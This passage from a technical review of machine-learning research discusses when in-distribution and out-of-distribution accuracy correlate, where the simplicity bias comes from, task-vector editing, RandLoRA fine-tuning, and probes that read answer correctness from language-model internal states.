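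For example, Miller and colleagues tested 1,060 models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 on a newer set that other researchers collected in much the same way. A line relating accuracy on the old data to accuracy on the new accounted for 99.7% of the variation. The figure was 98.4% for satellite images from later years, and 88.1% for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, with models first trained on a large general set of photographs. Models usually did worse on the new data, but those that did better on the old data also did better on the new. The researchers conclude that "improving in-distribution performance reliably improves out-of-distribution performance as well", but leave open whether it is the best way to do so.

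They also report exceptions, including Camelyon17, where models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on the new one. Both sides therefore accept that the relationship does not always hold, but they disagree about whether it can reverse, so that better accuracy on familiar data goes with worse accuracy on new data. In a large 2022 study, Wenzel and colleagues had examined many datasets and seen no such trade-off.

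In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that models with higher accuracy on data from familiar hospitals sometimes had lower accuracy on data from a new one. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data. They then repeated this with the diversity penalty from 2021, which produced 24 models per run. In many of the plots, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the familiar ones and then fell. The fall is obvious among the diverse models. It also appears with ordinary training, but over such a narrow range that it is visible only in enlarged plots.

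The choice of models can determine whether accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones are positively or negatively correlated. In an invented example, suppose an object's shape gives the right answer 80% of the time everywhere, while the background gives it 95% of the time on familiar images and 30% on new ones. A fully trained model that uses the background for a fifth of images and shape for the rest scores 83% on familiar images and 70% on new ones. If training stops early and the model guesses on half the images, it scores 66.5% and 60%, so comparing these two models gives a positive correlation. But a fully trained model that uses the background for three fifths of images scores 89% and 50%, and comparing it with the first model gives a negative correlation. A study will therefore tend to find a positive correlation if its models differ mostly in how well they have learned,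 and a negative one if they differ in which features they use.

Teney and colleagues found a related effect in their own data when they kept only ordinary models trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks in one plot. The falling pattern vanished, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported, with similar accuracy on familiar data and widely varying accuracy on new data. Tuning every model for familiar data has much the same effect. Lynch and colleagues found no correlation on their benchmark, Spawrious, but all their methods scored 98% to 99% on familiar data, so there was hardly any variation to correlate.

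This explains the results of Wenzel and colleagues well, but less so those of Miller and colleagues, who did vary the length of training. On CIFAR-10 they tested networks after every pass through the data, and the points stayed on the same line. The positive trend is probably real for mild changes in the data.

Teney and colleagues tested five other datasets and report inverse patterns on four. The trade-off was clear for sorting preprint abstracts by subject across time periods, and for waterbirds, a synthetic dataset that swaps the usual backgrounds of two kinds of bird. It was less consistent for toxic comments and small for yearbook portraits. For hospital readmissions, the correlation was mostly positive.

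They also prove that a trade-off can arise in linear regression when a spurious feature equals the answer plus noise, and the amount of noise differs between familiar and new data. Suppose the answer has variance 1, the noise has variance 0.25 in training and 4 in the new data, and the regression has no other inputs. Adding the feature cuts the average squared error from 1 to 0.2 on familiar data but raises it from 1 to 2.6 on new data.

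Sanyal, Hu and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion with a different approach in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024). They found that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the correlation negative, and proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's out-of-distribution error under these conditions.

Teney and colleagues suggest that small differences between the old and new data leave the positive trend in place, larger ones weaken or reverse it, and extreme ones leave no model performing well. They call this ordering informal, and it can't be used to predict which case will apply to a given task. More training data from the same source would not resolve this either, because a larger sample has the same biases. The safest course is to test the model on at least a small labelled sample from wherever it will be used.

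Where the positive trend does hold, it can reduce the need for labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that the rate at which pairs of models agree with each other also follows a line, so researchers can estimate accuracy on new data from unlabelled examples.

### Where the simplicity bias comes from

In 2021 Teney and his co-authors wrote that changing a network's architecture has no effect on the simplicity bias, and attributed the bias partly to the training procedure. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues overturned this in *Neural Redshift* (2024), which examined untrained networks. They gave each network random weights, computed its output over a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting function in three ways: how quickly the output oscillates, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compresses.

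The result depended heavily on the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The most common choice, ReLU, leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Almost every random ReLU network computed a simple function, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. With sine and other wavy or curved activations, the functions became much more complicated as depth and weights grew. Two standard components, residual connections and layer normalisation, also kept functions simple. Adding more units per layer made no difference.

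Trained networks showed the same preference. On an arithmetic task with a rapidly repeating pattern, ReLU networks fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activations succeeded after the team tuned them towards complexity. In another test, both a handwritten digit and a band of colour predicted the answer. Networks tuned towards simple functions used the colour, while those tuned to a middle level of complexity did best on the digit.

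These experiments are good evidence that architecture is a major source of the bias, though not the only one. Most of the networks were small, and Teney and colleagues say their results do not rule out a contribution from training. They also built a network with no preference for simple functions, and it was practically useless, so removing the bias altogether is not a solution.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang, Abbasnejad and colleagues ask which tasks the bias suits. Their method learns an activation function for each dataset. An inner loop trains a network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusts the function to improve accuracy on held-out data. Each round starts from new random weights so that the function will also work in networks trained later.

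On four standard image classification datasets, the learned functions gave little or no improvement. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. The simplicity bias therefore seems near-optimal for these tasks. This is consistent with the work on shortcuts, which do no harm when the test images resemble the training images, as they do here.

Results differed on 16 real datasets of tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). Ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees there, and learned activations closed the gap, probably because a small change in a table, such as from Friday to Saturday, can change the answer abruptly. Even so, simple functions worked best on some of the tables.

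The networks also improved when they had to predict an image's class as a number instead of choosing from a list. This is weaker evidence, because the numbering can be arbitrary. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes alphabetically, which puts birds between cars and cats, so the numbering itself makes the function the network must learn jagged.

In studying shortcuts, Teney and colleagues found that different learned activations can steer a network towards different features of an image. Someone still has to supply data or knowledge that identifies the right feature, as with the collections of models in 2021. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), by other researchers, proposes a new frequency-based measure of simplicity bias and uses it to distinguish between kinds of image task, instead of treating the bias as good for all of them.

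## Adapting and examining large pre-trained models

Fully fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of memory and produces another full-sized copy for every task. In more recent papers, Abbasnejad and colleagues argue that people can adapt, combine or correct a pre-trained model with fewer resources by working directly on its weights and internal states. Colleagues led all five papers below, and Abbasnejad is the last author of three and a middle author of two.

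### Task vectors

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pre-trained)

If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.62, that entry of the task vector is 0.12. Earlier researchers had found that adding several task vectors to a pre-trained model gives one model that does fairly well on all the tasks, and that subtracting a task vector makes the model worse at the corresponding task. They usually multiplied the vectors by a single number to control the strength of the edit.

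Zhang, Albert and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Composition using Task Vectors with Learned Anisotropic Scaling*, learn a separate scale for each block of weights, such as one weight matrix in one layer. Their method, aTLAS, sets the weights to

θ = θ₀ + Σᵢ Λᵢτᵢ

where θ₀ is the pre-trained model and Λᵢ multiplies each block of task vector i by its own learned number. Suppose a vector has two blocks with changes of 0.2 and 0.4. A single scale of 0.5 turns them into 0.1 and 0.2, but separate scales of 1 and 0 keep the first change and drop the second. With n vectors and m blocks, training adjusts only mn numbers.

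The team tested aTLAS on CLIP, the image-and-caption model that Bella also adapts. On eight image datasets, the smallest version of CLIP averaged 48.1% without adaptation. Adding eight task vectors with a single scale raised this to 70.1%, and aTLAS raised it to 85.0%, about 94% of what separately fine-tuned models achieve. Both methods set their scales using the same validation images. The team also subtracted task vectors to lower accuracy on a target dataset while preserving it on ImageNet, a large general set of photographs. A single scale cut average accuracy on the targets from 48.1% to 23.2%, and aTLAS cut it to 18.8% with a slightly smaller loss of accuracy on ImageNet.

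Task vectors can also help with tasks they did not come from. For each of 22 datasets, Zhang and colleagues left out that dataset's own vector and learned to combine the other 21. Average accuracy rose from 60.4% to 66.0% with one labelled image per class, and to 72.8% with sixteen. With no labels, aTLAS reached 66.9% by treating the model's most confident predictions as labels. The usual approach, which adjusts the normalisation layers, reached 62.2% and trained 30,000 parameters, compared with 3,500 for aTLAS.

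Low-rank adaptation did better when training data were plentiful. Zhang and colleagues overcame this by splitting each block into up to 1,200 pieces, each with its own scale, but doing so gives up much of the saving. A task vector also works only with the pre-trained model it came from.

Memory is another constraint. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) puts the memory needed to learn scales over 72 fine-tuned copies of a small vision model at more than 200 gigabytes. It compresses the collection, keeping up to 97% of the performance with a quarter as many vectors. *Variational Task Vector Composition* (2025) learns the scales separately for each input instead of using one mixture for a whole task.

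Underspecification also affects adaptation without labels. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took an existing method that makes a model more confident on new images and ran it five times with different random seeds. All five runs ended with nearly the same confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. To address this, the team adapts several sets of normalisation layers, encourages them to differ from one another and averages their predictions. It reports gains of 1% to 4%.

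### Splitting task vectors

Task vectors can interfere with each other because they overlap. The vectors for handwritten digits and house numbers both contain changes that help a model recognise digits, so adding them may apply those changes too strongly. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues split each vector into a shared part and a unique part so that each can be scaled separately.

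The method compares two task vectors using their updates W₁ and W₂ to the same weight matrix. Each update can change the layer's output only in certain directions, which make up its column space. Let P₁ and P₂ be the projections onto the two column spaces. The eigenvalues of P₁P₂ are squared cosines of angles between the spaces, so a direction in both spaces has an eigenvalue of 1, and a direction in one space at right angles to the other has an eigenvalue of 0. The team counts directions with eigenvalues above 0.85 as shared, which allows an angle of up to about 23 degrees. Projecting an update onto the shared directions gives its shared part, and the remainder is its unique part.

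This works only if each update leaves some directions unchanged. Two full-rank square updates can each change the output in every direction, so every direction would count as shared. The method therefore needs low-rank updates, or a step that first drops the weakest directions.

On the same eight image datasets, adding the shared parts as extra vectors raised plain task arithmetic from 69.0% to 73.6% and AdaMerging, which learns its scales without labels, from 80.1% to 82.5%. AdaMerging had already gained ten points by using a separate scale for each layer, so finer scaling helped more than the split did. Some of the split's gain may come from extra scales, since eight vectors form 28 pairs and each pair adds a shared part.

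The results on toxic text are stronger evidence. Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a language model, on toxic text and took the task vector. They removed what it shared with seven unrelated fine-tuned models, then subtracted the rest from the original model. The toxicity score on the ToxiGen benchmark fell from 79.1 to 32.1, compared with 73.1 when they subtracted the whole vector and 39.9 with the best earlier method. The abstract reports a 47% reduction, but the score fell by 47 points, which is 59% of the original score. Average accuracy on four general tests fell from 35.9% to between 34.2% and 34.7%, whereas subtracting the whole vector lowered it to 31.5%.

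### Does rank limit cheap fine-tuning?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the technique behind Bella, writes the update to a weight matrix as a product BA. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, so LoRA trains 16,000 numbers, 1.6% as many as the full matrix contains. An update of rank 8 can change the layer's output in only eight independent directions.

LoRA sometimes scores lower than full fine-tuning, either because it trains too few numbers or because the rank is too low. Raising LoRA's rank doesn't settle which, since it increases both. Albert, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RandLoRA*, separate the two with an update of the form

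ΔW = Σⱼ BⱼΛⱼAΓⱼ

The matrices Bⱼ and A are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the diagonal matrices Λⱼ and Γⱼ, which rescale them. With ten terms of rank 100 for the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, each term has 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 trainable numbers. The total is 11,000, fewer than for the rank-8 LoRA update, but the sum can reach rank 1,000.

Even with full rank, RandLoRA cannot produce every possible update, because 11,000 numbers cannot reproduce an arbitrary matrix with a million entries. The paper's theorem bounds the total error at nε if each of the n random terms comes within ε of its share of the ideal update. The paper assumes, but does not prove, that ε is small, so the case for RandLoRA depends on experiments.

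The most direct experiment varies the rank while keeping the number of trained weights equal. With CLIP, LoRA at rank 32 averaged 83.7% across 22 image datasets. A version of RandLoRA restricted to rank 32 averaged 83.6%, which suggests that the random matrices do not themselves give an advantage. RandLoRA averaged 85.3% at rank 384 and 86.0% at rank 768.

The next table gives average accuracy in per cent for other comparisons with similar numbers of trained weights. The first row repeats the CLIP comparison using the paper's detailed results, which have lower scores but the same gap.

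| Model and training data | LoRA | RandLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 151 million weights, full image datasets | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| CLIP, 428 million weights, full image datasets | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| DINOv2, full image datasets | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, 170,000 reasoning examples | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, 15,000 reasoning examples | 83.1 | 81.3 |

On the smaller CLIP model, RandLoRA almost matched full fine-tuning, which scored 84.5%. RandLoRA's advantage was small on DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. Albert and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's features already suit classification and need little change. On Llama 3, with only 15,000 examples, RandLoRA did worse than LoRA and took 67% longer to train.

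Rank therefore seems to limit LoRA on CLIP when data is plentiful, but there is much less sign of this on the other models. Searches found no 2025 or 2026 test by another group that varies rank while holding the number of trained weights fixed, so the claim still rests on one team's experiments.

### Reading correctness from internal states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a change to the token's internal state, a long list of numbers. Researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the state at one layer to predict a property such as whether an answer is correct.

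Such probes may learn shortcuts, such as words that happen to be common in one dataset's correct answers. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 workshop paper in which Azizian and colleagues found that the directions separating correct from incorrect answers often differ completely between tasks. When they do, a probe trained on one task fails on another.

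*Truth as a Trajectory* (TaT) uses the changes between layers instead of the states themselves:

d = h(next layer) − h(current layer)

where h is a token's internal state. The reasoning is that much of a state simply records which words are present, and subtraction removes whatever stays the same from one layer to the next. The method lines up the changes for every token at every layer, so 50 tokens in a 32-layer model give 1,600 steps. An LSTM, a small network that processes a sequence in order, then estimates the probability that a proposed answer is correct. The team had first tried simpler measures, such as the size of each change and how sharply the path turns, but none worked consistently.

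The reasoning tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The team trained the classifier on one question-answering dataset and tested it on others. On Llama, TaT's average on the new datasets was higher than a linear probe's for all eight training sets, by 0.8 to 11.7 points.

The results behind these averages are uneven. The probe beat TaT in 26 of the 64 pairings of a training set with a different test set, once by more than 16 points. Damirchi and colleagues describe these losses as few and marginal, which understates them. Two test sets, BoolQ and StoryCloze, account for nearly 90% of TaT's total gain, and on the other seven the average gain is under one point.

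Another strange result is that a classifier trained on science questions scored 96.9% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, while one trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1%. This may be real transfer, but it would be worth checking whether the answers can be guessed from their format.

The case for using changes instead of states is even weaker. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on new datasets, again for Llama.

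| Training set | Linear probe | Changes, order ignored | States in order | Changes in order (TaT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 73.2 | 83.6 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 72.8 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 72.7 | 69.9 | 76.8 |

The same LSTM did better with the original states on two of the three training sets, though much worse on OpenBookQA. Keeping the changes in order helped every time. Most of the improvement over the probe therefore seems to come from using the whole sequence and a more flexible classifier, and the subtraction adds little on average.

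The toxicity tests lead to a similar conclusion. Using four models, the team trained on one dataset and tested on ToxiGen, where toxic meaning is often implicit. TaT scored between 81.4% and 84.2%, and the linear probe between 62.2% and 79.6%. The version that uses the original states was at most 2.3 points behind TaT and was ahead on Qwen2.5 14B.

TaT evaluates supplied answers, so these tests do not show that it can find mistakes in reasoning that a model generates. TaT also does not reveal which features the LSTM uses. Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge both limits. A model can also reach a correct answer through a shortcut, so correctness is only indirect evidence of sound reasoning.

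Outside evidence supports Azizian and colleagues' argument that simple probes transfer badly. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) examines a model's internal states during reasoning, before the answer appears. It reports a strong signal of whether the reasoning will end in a correct answer, but the signal differs by kind of step, such as planning or recalling a fact, so a single linear probe for all steps works poorly. This gives a reason to try more flexible classifiers, though the paper does not test TaT. TaT's results vary so much between datasets that anyone using it to monitor a model should first check it on labelled examples from the new task.
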